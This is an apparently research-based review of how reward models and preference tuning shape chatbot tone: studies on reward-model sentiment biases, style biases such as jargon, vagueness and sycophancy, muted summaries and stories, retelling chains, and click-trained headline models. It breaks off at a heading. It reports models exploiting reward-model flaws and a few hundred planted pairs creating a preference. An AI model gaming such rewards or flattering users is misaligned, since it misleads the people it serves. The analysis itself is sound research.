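Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a piece of text that a language model handles as a unit, such as a word, part of a word or a scrap of computer code. Nine of the reward models were in the top twenty on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Four of the ten derive from Google's Gemma 2 language models, which have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and six from Meta's Llama 3 models, which have about 128,000.

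A small Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words like "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words about rape and murder. A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest, and most of its lowest-scoring answers were fragments of code.

The researchers measured the pattern using two published lists of positive and negative words, one of which rates each word from −5 to 5. Positive words scored higher than negative ones for the "greatest" and "best" thing, but negative words scored higher for the "worst" thing.

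They also measured how much the score changes with each step on the sentiment scale (the slope), separately for positive and negative words. A steeper slope for positive words means that the reward model's scores differ more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones.

| Question asks for | Words with higher scores | Where the slope is steeper | Models that show this slope pattern |
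|---|---|---|---|
| The greatest thing | Positive | Among positive words | 8 of 10 |
| The best thing | Positive | Among positive words | 9 of 10 |
| The worst thing | Negative | Among negative words | 5 of 10 |

The experiment mainly shows that these reward models' scores depend on the question. Neither negative nor positive words scored highly on every question, as they would if the models had a general taste for bad or good news. "Despair" is a better answer than "love" to a question about the worst thing ever, so a reward model that scores it higher is working correctly. To reveal a general taste, the experiment would have needed a question that called for neither good things nor bad ones.

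Reward models may be weaker at judging negative answers, since the slopes followed the expected pattern in only half the models for "worst". Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be partly due to how developers collect labels. Raters say only which answer is better, which may teach reward models finer distinctions among positive answers than among negative ones. If so, a reward model might be poor at telling a good warning about a bleeding mole from a clumsy one.

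Both of the models described above also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that the models learned to mark down the words themselves because they appear too often in the unsafe answers that raters reject. Unsafe answers often contain words about danger too, so those words could also get low scores.

### Longer answers

There are too many possible longer answers to score them all, so the researchers used a search algorithm that starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps some of them for others that raise the score. They ran it on only one reward model, the small Gemma-based one.

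For "What is the best thing ever?", a garbled tribute to "authentic Love" scored highest, at 9.7. A garbled statement that there was "no universal best thing" scored 9.3. For "What is the worst thing ever?", answers that treated the question as a matter of opinion did especially well. One search started from a row of x's and ended with an answer that included the words "Never measurable, debated", which scored 7.5. Christian and colleagues suspect that the model generally avoids negative sentiment, even where it would be appropriate.

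That would be the opposite of a taste for negativity, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a few searches, which produced incoherent text that no chatbot would write. For the question about the worst thing "in one word", the searches did converge on "regret" and "despair".

The lower scores for "worst" are also weak evidence of avoidance. Training uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so scores for different questions may not be on the same scale. A better test would compare answers to a single question, such as an evasive and a direct answer about the worst thing, both fluent and of the same length.

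### A comparison with 1.8 million human choices

EloEverything is a website that shows visitors two things, such as sliced bread and a bike lane, and asks which they rank higher. Christian and colleagues collected 1,805,124 of these choices, which 12,515 users made among roughly 7,500 items. They then had the ten reward models score the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

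The average correlation (Kendall's τ) between the human ranking and a reward model's ranking was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For two items picked at random, people and a reward model would agree on the order about 65% of the time, while two reward models would agree about 78% of the time.

The models tended to rank emotional concepts higher than people did. Five of the ten put "Unconditional love" first, while the models ranked "Universe", the human favorite, 320th on average. This may reflect a taste for pleasant emotions.

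People put the Holocaust last, and most of the models ranked it considerably higher. The models matched people poorly on disliked items in general, so this difference may not reflect a taste for horror. The correlation was 0.08 among the 100 items that people ranked lowest and 0.19 among the 100 they ranked highest. The comparison is also rough, because the website's visitors saw pictures, answered a vaguer question and were not the raters whose choices trained the models.

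### What the starting model contributes

In the one-word experiment, common words tended to outscore rare ones. After the researchers adjusted for sentiment, this still held in eight of the ten models for "worst", five for "greatest" and two for "best". Raters have no obvious reason to reward a word for being common. This preference may be left over from pretraining, when the language model that later becomes the reward model learns to predict the next token from an enormous amount of text.

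Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for other inherited biases. They gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about good things and half about bad things. They then compared the ranks of two groups of words that psychologists use to study values. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

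When the question was about good things, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten top-scoring answers of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

To test whether differences in the training labels explained this, the researchers trained their own reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, with the same labels and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, overcoming the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs still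 showed a striking gap, although that team's method deliberately preserves some of the starting model's abilities.

The same difference exists in the language models before anyone trains them on preferences. To show this, the researchers took the formula for the ideal tuned model and solved it for the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

If we treat Gemma as the starting model, π_ref, and Llama as the tuned one, π*, then r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The researchers weighted each logarithm by the token's average probability under the two models, so that tokens neither model would produce hardly counted. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" ranked first of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last. They repeated this with 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time.

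A skew in a reward model therefore need not come from its raters. The experiments did not test negativity or alarm, so they don't show that reward models inherit a taste for either from their starting models. But the labels can correct the starting model only on traits that differ between the paired answers. Movva and colleagues found no alarm feature in their analysis, which suggests that few pairs differ in alarm. If so, pretraining may influence the score for alarm more than raters do.

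Researchers who found a skew toward negativity and drama could look for its source by training reward models from several pretrained language models on the same labels. If the skew changed with the pretrained model, pretraining would be at least partly responsible. If it stayed the same, the labels would be the more likely source, but pretraining could still be responsible because different language models learn from much the same internet text. Training again with the winners and losers assigned at random would help separate the two explanations, since the raters could not have caused any skew that remained.

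### When scores depart from the labels

Reward models can also learn a preference from human judgments that the raters don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, a language model wrote pairs of answers to 100 questions, and the answers in each pair differed mainly in that feature. A vague answer about the benefits of exercise, for example, might say that it "supports health, and enhances well-being" without explaining how. Four open reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair.

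On average, people slightly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12 with their preferences), while a strong reward model favored them (+0.36). Reward models disagreed with the majority of the judges on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

In 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. When only one used a list, it won 65.5% of the time. The labels therefore favored jargon, but only slightly.

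Part of the contrast between slight and strong preferences arises because the researchers recorded which answer scored higher, but not by how much. Suppose a reward model learns the 54.4% preference exactly. It then gives jargon a bonus of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points. If the two answers in each pair differ only in jargon, that small bonus is enough for the answer with jargon to score higher in 100% of pairs. A similar count for alarm could make a faint preference look strong, so a test should also report the size of the score gap.

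But the counting cannot explain why people and reward models have opposite preferences. A likely reason is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise. Raters choose the expert answer, and the reward model learns to raise scores partly for the jargon. When the researchers added only jargon, people had no reason to prefer the new version, but the reward model still scored it higher.

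A reward model could learn to score alarming answers highly in the same way. If answers that dwell on danger also tend to be more thorough, and raters choose them for their thoroughness, the model may score "leftover rice can poison you" above the calm version, even though the same raters would have preferred the calm one in a direct comparison.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models with extra training pairs. They started with pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, then rewrote only the losing answer to add it. After this training, the reward models disagreed with people on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often people and reward models chose the answer with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

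| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Training the reward models to score lists and sycophantic answers lower moved them slightly further from people's choices, because they had already chosen lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often.

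An earlier experiment shows how few labels it takes to create a preference. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed all answers with lists from a preference dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining data scored the version with a list higher in 51% of test pairs, which is close to no preference. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. Adding 0.14% more data raised the figure to 71.5%, and adding 0.7%, or about 500 pairs at most, raised it to 77.5%. Doubling that amount raised it only to 79.5%.

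The small addition could have such a large effect because it was almost the only evidence about lists in the dataset. The two answers in each added pair also differed only in the list, so nothing else could explain the choice. Raters are never that consistent about how alarming an answer is. But if a dataset has few pairs whose answers differ in how alarming they are, a few hundred in which raters happened to prefer the more alarming answer could have a large influence on the score.

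A preference can also spread from one subject to others. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained reward models on harmful examples from a narrow area. Two of these models scored harmful advice higher in 86% to 97% of pairs from other areas, but lost less than 5.5 points on a standard benchmark. A preference for harrowing fiction might likewise spread to factual answers, and a developer who checked only the benchmark might not notice.

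### The nearest tests to alarm

No published study appears to have tested how reward models score matched calm and alarming answers. One reason may be that researchers mostly test for biases they have already chosen. According to *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), most work on bias in reward models deals with one bias at a time or requires researchers to specify it in advance. They have often picked length and sycophancy, but apparently not alarm.

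Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (first titled *Misaligned by Reward*), tested 27 models for social bias, covering stereotypes, safety and moral judgment. They did not cover alarm either, but in one relevant part of their work they gave five leading reward models thousands of pairs of short descriptions of situations. The descriptions in each pair were about the same length, and one was more pleasant than the other.

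When the prompt was a fixed yes-or-no question about whether the situation was pleasant, the models scored the description of the more pleasant situation higher in 42% to 59% of pairs. When the prompt asked for a description of a pleasant situation, they did so in 69% to 79% of pairs. As with the "greatest" and "worst" questions, the scores depended on what the prompt requested. The first result is only weak evidence against a strong general taste for either pleasant or unpleasant content, because a description of a situation is a strange reply to a yes-or-no question.

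Their results on stereotypes also show how an average can mislead. One model scored the sentence that went against a stereotype higher in 36% of pairs about gender and 57% of pairs about race, but its figure for all pairs was 49%, which looks neutral. A reward model could likewise score alarming answers higher when the topic is health and calm answers higher when it is politics, yet show no preference on average.

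*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a matched test of negativity. It had a language model rewrite answers to make them more positive or more negative and "change *nothing* else", but language models do change other things. In one example, a film review full of typing errors scored −7.6. When asked only for a version that didn't start with a vowel, the language model also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6.

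Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite makes the review start with a vowel again but keeps the corrections, and it also scores −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the first letter makes no difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same method to make their pairs.

Reber and colleagues found that sentiment affected reward more than a simple comparison of positive and negative texts had suggested. They print ten examples from HH-RLHF with scores from one reward model. The positive rewrite scored higher than the negative one in eight examples, lower in one, and the same in one. For instance, an answer that called bouillabaisse a "wonderful example" of seafood soup scored 0.102, while one that called it a "disappointing example" scored 0.051.

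Some of these comparisons are unfair to the negative version. For example, the rewriting changed a fact when it turned vegetables that were "popular choices" into "unpopular choices". The negative version scored higher in only one case, by a tiny margin. It described someone as "suffering from" a cigarette a day instead of "enjoying" one, and that wording is arguably the better fit. The examples agree with Revel and colleagues' finding that a reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF favored positive sentiment.

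The nearest evidence on excitement concerns exclamation marks. Zhang and colleagues compared answers containing exclamation marks with the same answers after removing them. Three open reward models scored the version with exclamation marks higher in only 28.5%, 34.5% and 38% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model used as a judge, chose that version 80.5% of the time. Where developers use AI models to label preferences, reward models could therefore learn a preference for excited prose from the AI judge rather than from people.

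These results make it unlikely that the open reward models researchers have tested broadly favor negative wording. They are much weaker evidence about whether the models favor alarming wording. Calling a soup disappointing makes an answer worse for almost any purpose, but a frightening first sentence about leftover rice may resemble the careful safety advice that raters reward. The reward models behind the leading chatbots are private, and they may differ from the open ones as much as the open ones differ from each other.

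## How models write when tuned on rater approval

The open reward models that researchers have tested mostly score positive wording above negative wording, so models tuned on such scores should write more gently than they did before tuning. Most studies of summaries, forecasts and stories find that chatbots write more mildly than people. But only a few studies compare the same model before and after tuning, and it is hard to tell from them which part of the tuning made the difference.

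### Summaries that lose their emotion

Summaries are convenient for studying changes of tone because each one can be compared with its source. For example, if a post about a landlord is furious and its summary is calm, the summarizer has removed the anger.

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two open language models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. They first trained the models to imitate example summaries, then tuned them using either a reward model with a KL penalty or direct preference optimization (DPO).

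To measure tone, they used software to score how positive or negative each summary was, then computed the spread of the scores, which they call sentiment variance. It would be zero if every summary were neutral, so a fall in variance means blander summaries. It doesn't show whether the summaries lost more anger or more joy.

| Training | Weight of the penalty, β | Sentiment variance | Change from the starting model |
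|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (the starting model) | – | 0.210 | – |
| Reward model | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| Reward model | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| Reward model | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

Three people rated 50 pairs of summaries and also found the tuned model's summaries more neutral, with an average expressiveness of 2.1, compared with 3.4 for the starting model.

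A companion paper, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026), compares summaries with their sources in eight languages. Sentiment variance was 25% lower in the English summaries than in the sources, and 38% lower in the Hungarian ones. The drop was also larger in Arabic and Finnish than in English.

The figures for the eight languages are weaker evidence about tuning. They compare tuned summaries with sources, not with the starting model's summaries, so shortening alone might account for the loss. The researchers also kept only sources with a clear sentiment, and texts chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely on a second measurement, even without being toned down. Machine translation produced the versions in other languages and may have changed how emotional they were.

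### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

In their summary of the results, Krasitskii and colleagues attribute about 82% of the negative effect on the probability of emotional words to the KL penalty. They split each training update into parts due to the reward, the penalty and clipping, which limits the size of an update. They then estimated how much each part raised or lowered that probability.

Their table supports a different reading. Of the penalty's own effect on emotional words, 82% was downward, compared with 58% for the reward and 75% for clipping. These three downward shares add up to 215%, so they can't be shares of one total. The multilingual paper does divide up a total, with 62% for the penalty, 28% for the reward and 10% for clipping.

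Even 62% is hard to reconcile with how the penalty works, since a stronger penalty holds the model closer to its starting point. The starting model had the highest sentiment variance of all, so the variance should have climbed back toward 0.210 as β rose. Instead, it fell to 0.073. The DPO models, where β plays a similar role, show the same trend.

One explanation is that weak tuning toward the reward model makes summaries neutral while strong tuning makes them emotional again, a reversal like the one in the earlier example of the hysterical answers. If so, the reward would cause the loss of emotion, and the penalty would only determine how much was lost. It's also possible that training stopped far from the optimum, or that the penalty in the researchers' code didn't match the formula.

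Their proposed remedy gives some support to the last possibility. They weakened the penalty for emotional words only, and the variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158 or 0.167, depending on how much they weakened it. So the penalty, as they implemented it, probably suppressed emotion. A simple check would be to repeat the training with a very large β. If the summaries still lost their emotion, the penalty would not be keeping the model close to the original model.

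The evidence that these tuned models wrote blander summaries is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they did. But a fall in sentiment variance can't show whether a summary toned down an exaggerated article or a warranted warning.

### Forecasts of conflict

A model might also play down conflict when it predicts what people will do. In *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave language models the start of real conversations and asked how likely a particular outcome was. The bad emotional outcomes included a personal attack in an argument between Wikipedia editors, a refusal to donate to charity, and unhappiness among people bargaining over camping supplies.

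GPT-4's forecasts for these outcomes were about 11 percentage points too low on average, and Llama-2-chat 70B's were about 6 points too low. Across all outcomes, including neutral ones such as whether Wikipedia would delete an article, both models were only about 1 point too low. Sicilia and colleagues suggest that human preference tuning may be responsible, since raters presumably dislike conflict.

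But they did not test the models before tuning, and one of their results counts against the idea. The 7B version of Llama-2-chat, a smaller model from the same family, was only 0.4 points too low. If preference tuning reliably produced this bias, the smaller model should have had it too.

These models are now several generations old, and newer studies measure something slightly different. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compares how strongly models and people express emotions about their relationships with others. Every model tested favored positive emotions over negative ones by a wider margin than people did. This fits the older result, but it doesn't show whether the models also underestimate the chance of a quarrel.

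Tuning does not seem to make models worse at detecting emotion. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested how well the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distinguished emotions in clinical descriptions that never named them. The pretrained version scored 0.988 and the tuned version 0.981, where 1 is perfect. A chatbot that plays down a conflict may therefore still have represented it accurately.

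### Stories with less conflict

Fiction is the hard case, because readers usually want the drama that would be out of place in an answer about rice.

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares Wikipedia plot synopses of recent films with synopses GPT-4 wrote from the same titles, genres and opening situations. Trained annotators labeled how the hero's fortunes changed in 440 synopses. Stories of steady decline made up 14.6% of the human synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's. Stories that fall, rise and fall again made up 9.3% of the human synopses and 1.7% of GPT-4's. Steady rises from misery to happiness were about three times as common in GPT-4's synopses as in the human ones.

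GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax too early, which left less room for suspense. Its heroes' emotions were milder and more positive than those in the human synopses, and both differences grew in the second half. Tian and colleagues mention tuning on human feedback as one possible explanation but don't test it.

Models from early 2026 still had trouble with suspense. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured suspense by how hard a story's ending is to guess. After each sentence, one language model writes 100 possible endings from the text so far, and another counts how many fail to match the real ending. If 85 fail, the ending is still very hard to guess at that point.

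| Stories | Wrong guesses, whole story | Wrong guesses, last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Amateur stories from writing workshops | 69.3% | 31.1% |
| Amateur stories from an open website | 65.6% | 37.5% |
| Ten top-ranked language models | 63.0% | 21.5% |

The guessing model may predict other models' stories easily because it writes in a similar way. As a check, five expert readers rated the tension in six stories, and their ranking agreed fairly well with the measure (a correlation of 0.66). But models wrote all six stories, so the check can't show whether the comparison with human authors is fair.

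Neither study shows what tuning contributes, because that requires comparing the same model before and after tuning. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with OLMo 32B, an open model with versions available from four successive stages of training: pretraining, imitation of example answers, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. Each version continued the same 3,353 stories from several points, and software labeled the main emotion of every sentence. The results for stories from *The New Yorker* were roughly as follows.

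| Sentences that express | Human authors | OLMo before tuning | OLMo after all tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| No strong emotion | 29% | 13% | 45% |

This is the best evidence on whether tuning makes models more dramatic, and it strongly indicates that tuning makes them less so. The pretrained model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the authors did, and the tuned model wrote less than half as much. Tuning reduced negativity less than drama, since sadness and warmth changed comparatively little after the imitation stage.

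In Li and colleagues' rounded figures, tuning narrowed the gap between the model and the human authors from 27 to 12.5 percentage points for conflict and from 12 to 8 for surprise, and left it at 16 for neutral sentences. These figures do not support their claim that the tuned model, now more muted than the human authors, was further from them than before.

Tuning looks better still in their tests of other models. Conflict and surprise together make up 41% of the human sentences. Tuning lowered this share from 67.6% to 38.9% in a Qwen model, from 68.4% to 35.3% in a Llama model and from 55.1% to 32.8% in a Gemma model. All three ended somewhat below the human level but much nearer to it than they began. On the amateur stories, which have less conflict and surprise, the final OLMo version was only 6 or 7 points below the human writers.

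It is less clear how much of the change is due to preferences. The pretrained model received only the raw story, while the later versions were also told to continue it, so comparing them mixes the effects of training and prompt. Comparing the imitation and DPO versions avoids this problem. When OLMo continued the same opening five times, the stylistic variation among its attempts was 83% of the pretrained level after imitation and about 40% after DPO. Preference tuning therefore seems to have made the stories more alike. But Li and colleagues did not examine the preference pairs, so we don't know whether the winning answers were blander, or whether it was people who chose them.

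### What readers reward in a story

If raters preferred stories with little conflict, the flattening would accurately reflect their taste, but there is little evidence on whether they do. *Fabula* (2026) lists clichés, a lack of subtext, and moralistic and predictable endings among professional writers' objections to machine-written fiction. Ordinary readers may be less bothered. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), people rated eight suspense openings by human authors only slightly higher for surprise and engagement than openings by an ordinary language model, and the margins of error overlapped.

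Reddit upvotes may not be a better guide, even though thousands of people vote on stories there. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that stories with at least 10 points were 1.3 times as long as the others, and that many low-scoring "stories" were notices from moderators who had removed a post. A reward model trained on the raw votes could learn to favor length and avoid the wording of removal notices without learning anything about plot.

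Existing reward models do not capture readers' tastes in fiction well. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that they tend to favor fluent stories and do worse at judging creativity and characterization. A model tuned with them could score well with smooth prose and a dull plot, even if the people who labeled the data enjoy conflict.

AI judges have a similar weakness. Sui and colleagues cite a popular creative-writing benchmark on which an AI judge gave GPT-5.2's stories 83.8 points out of 100 and stories from *The New Yorker* 78.6. None of the benchmark's 22 criteria directly concerns tension. When a judge is told to consider tension, they say, it tends to reward urgent language and explicit statements of emotion without checking whether the story keeps the reader guessing. A developer who used such a judge to label preferences could end up with a model that writes predictable plots in urgent, emotional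 language.

The flatness probably comes more from how developers tune and prompt their models than from what the models are able to write. *Fabula* describes an experiment in which researchers trained leading models on the works of particular authors, and the resulting short passages did well with expert judges who did not know who had written them. Sui and colleagues closed about half the gap in tension between a model's writing and *The New Yorker*'s by having the model plan what to withhold from the reader before it wrote.

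### Retellings that keep the bad news

The main evidence for the opposite view comes from experiments in which each person retells a story to the next, as in the game of telephone. People tend to pass on the bad parts. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, negative emotional information was among the kinds most likely to be passed on. Information relevant to survival also had an advantage, but positive emotional information did not.

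In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had ChatGPT retell stories. It kept negative and threat-related details better than others, much as people do. This suggests that tuning at least did not remove the human preference for bad news.

The tone of a retelling also depends on what it adds, though. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* points out that Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted how many of the original details survived and ignored anything the reteller added. When 1,068 people instead rated the emotion of whole retellings, it stayed stable in both human and ChatGPT chains. The two results are compatible. For example, a retelling of a story with four bad details and four good ones could keep three of the bad and one of the good, then add two new good ones. It would keep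 three times as many bad details as good ones but still be as balanced as the original.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran a larger experiment with a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They wrote five versions of a post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion. They gave the model a post and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model did the same with the result, 100 times in a row, and a last copy passed the message on to a human reader. The researchers ran 100 of these chains for each emotion, and an AI judge identified the main emotion at several points.

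| Emotion of the original post | Recognizable after 100 retellings | Recognizable once addressed to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety and anger nearly always persisted when the models wrote for each other, which is consistent with Acerbi and Stubbersfield's finding. When a model then wrote a single message to a person, most of the anxious posts became hopeful. This last step is more relevant to users because chatbots normally write for people. This result comes from one model and one wording of the instruction, so another chatbot might not do the same.

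Strong emotion also faded over 100 retellings. On a scale from 1 to 7, a post full of capital letters and exclamation marks fell from 6.75 to 3.65, while a moderately emotional one fell only from 4.02 to 3.17.

When Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people either the original posts or the retold ones, the retold posts seemed less genuine, and readers were less inclined to "like" them. But people found retold texts about artificial sweeteners more credible and trustworthy than the originals. The comparison is loose because those texts varied in how certain they sounded, not in how emotional they were. Still, it suggests that raters may approve of a smooth, even tone in factual answers and dislike it in personal ones.

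Retelling can also make a danger more prominent without any alarming words, by dropping weaker considerations. One text gave several arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. When a model retold it, the arguments from safety and free speech mostly outlasted those from education and reputation. People who read the retold text rated the importance of safety 0.43 points higher on a five-point scale than readers of the original did.

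### Separating pretraining from tuning

All these chains used finished chatbots, except for one experiment described below, so they can't show where a preference came from. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* attributes the human-like biases in retelling to the human-written text that models learned from. That is plausible, but tuning could have strengthened the biases, weakened them or left them unchanged.

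Suppose a pretrained model keeps 80% of the threats in a story and 50% of the other details, and after tuning it keeps 65% and 50%. Tuning has halved its preference for threats, from 30 percentage points to 15. A researcher who tests only the tuned model will see the 15-point preference and may conclude that raters taught it to favor threats. To measure the effect of tuning, the researcher has to run the same chains with both versions.

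Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, did this for two models, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, although they measured overall positivity and not the survival of threats. They ran chains of 50 retellings from 20 different texts and scored positivity from −1 to 1. They then fitted a straight line:

final positivity = I + s × initial positivity

If s lies between −1 and 1, the tone of a text that goes through chain after chain settles at I/(1 − s), whatever it was at the start. With I = 0.2 and s = 0.5, a gloomy text at −0.6 reaches −0.1 after one chain and 0.15 after two, and settles at 0.4. If tuning on rater approval made models more negative, I/(1 − s) should be lower for the tuned versions.

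Perez and colleagues did not find a very significant shift in the level at which either positivity or toxicity settled. They suggest that the pretrained models may already have been close to what people prefer, perhaps because developers had filtered the training text.

Perez and colleagues' result could be consistent with the large drop in conflict that Li and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. If tuning replaced both quarrels and thrilling discoveries with neutral narration, the text's average positivity could stay much the same, and Perez and colleagues' score could easily miss the change. Their result is evidence that tuning did not make these two models more negative, but it is weak evidence about whether tuning changed how dramatic their writing was.

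Researchers could come closer to answering the question about raters by comparing retellings from before and after each stage of tuning, counting threats kept and reassurances added separately. The comparison before and after preference tuning would matter most, because both versions can follow the instruction to retell a story, which a pretrained model often can't. If the later version kept fewer threats or added more reassurance, preference tuning would have worked against the bias toward bad news that the model had learned from human writing.

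## How models write when tuned on clicks, votes and audience reactions

Tuning models on what audiences click or choose seems to make their writing more dramatic, while tuning on rater approval mostly makes it calmer. Few experiments on audience tuning have measured negativity separately. Companies have a reason to try this kind of tuning because they already test headlines, advertisements and emails on real readers. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) mentions researchers who trained language models on the results of such tests. The models wrote email subject lines that drew more clicks than human-written ones.

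### What a model learns from clicks

In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) measured how well language models can predict which headline readers will click. They used the Upworthy tests, excluding the period when the site failed to assign headlines at random. They trained models on tests from before October 2014, then gave them 2,892 pairs of headlines from later tests. Both headlines in each pair introduced the same story with the same picture, but one had drawn clearly more clicks.

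| Model | Pairs in which it picked the winner |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| A simple classifier based on words and word pairs, trained on clicks | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline got more clicks | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Qwen3 8B is an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Claude Opus 5.5 is a commercial model from Anthropic. Its accuracy on a sample of 600 pairs rose only from 70.2% to 73.7% when the researchers let it reason at length and took the majority of five answers. A model less than a tenth the size of Qwen3 8B did better after training on clicks.

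In one pair, the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20%. The alternative, which said that Batman has PTSD and ended "What gives?", had a rate of 0.27%. Opus and the untrained Qwen model picked the second headline, while the trained Qwen model picked the first.

Using a list of simple features, Gligorić and colleagues picked the winning headline in only 58% of the pairs with the largest differences in click rate. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers selected their pairs differently. But the gap suggests that a headline's wording explains much more of its success than any short list of features can capture. A reward model trained on clicks could therefore learn a lot about what draws readers, which may include alarm.

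One version of the training came very close to producing such a reward model. It gave each headline a score of its own:

chance of a click = σ(appeal of the story + score of the headline)

The separate term for the story keeps a dull headline from getting credit for a popular subject. This version was right on 87.4% of pairs. Jung and An point out that a model like this could serve as the reward for a system that writes headlines, but did not try it.

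### Which features of a headline the models favored

To find out where the models asked to pick winners went wrong, the researchers calculated how strongly each of seven features correlated with winning the test and with each model's picks. The features were words like "you", words like "I", question marks, digits, negation, length and emphasis.

The clearest mismatch concerned question marks, which had a correlation of −0.174 with winning. By a rough calculation, a headline with a question mark beat one without it only about a third of the time. When asked, Qwen3 8B picked the headline with the question mark about 58% of the time, and Opus about 43%. After training on clicks, Qwen3 8B also picked it about a third of the time.

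None of the seven features measures sentiment. Negation is a poor substitute, since "not bad" is mildly positive, and neither negation nor emphasis was clearly correlated with winning. The comparison therefore shows a gap between what models pick when asked and what readers click, but not that readers have a taste for negativity. It also doesn't show a gap between what people approve of and what they click, because no people were asked.

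The gap matters to developers who use AI models to label preferences. If a developer had asked an AI judge which headline readers would click, it would have favored headlines phrased as questions, or penalized them too little, and a reward model trained on its labels would have learned the same mistake.

Other signals depend less on wording. On a Chinese video app, the trained Qwen model could hardly predict from captions which of two videos a user would watch for longer (56% correct). It was much better at predicting which videos on another platform had a high ratio of likes to views. Tested on 200 new videos, using their titles and descriptions of a few frames, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 58% for a Claude model that was prompted but not trained for the task.

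### Experiments and ordinary records

Unlike Upworthy's tests, most records of clicks and shares come from ordinary use. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* warns that outside factors such as time trends can influence both the text and the response in such records. For example, newspapers may write more alarmingly during an epidemic, when people are reading more news anyway. A model trained on these records would attribute clicks caused by the epidemic to the alarming words.

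The difference could be very large. One more negative word raised Upworthy's click rate by 2.3%, while Watson and colleagues found that users shared negative articles 91% more than others, partly because the articles covered different events. Suppose a developer used the logarithm of expected clicks or shares as the reward. The reward gap would be about 0.02 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. With β = 0.1, tuning would raise the share of negative texts from 20% to about 24% in the first case and to more than 99% in the second. (The earlier estimate of 60% for Upworthy assumed a reward model that learned only which headline won, which puts the scores further apart.)

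### A generator rewarded for sensational headlines

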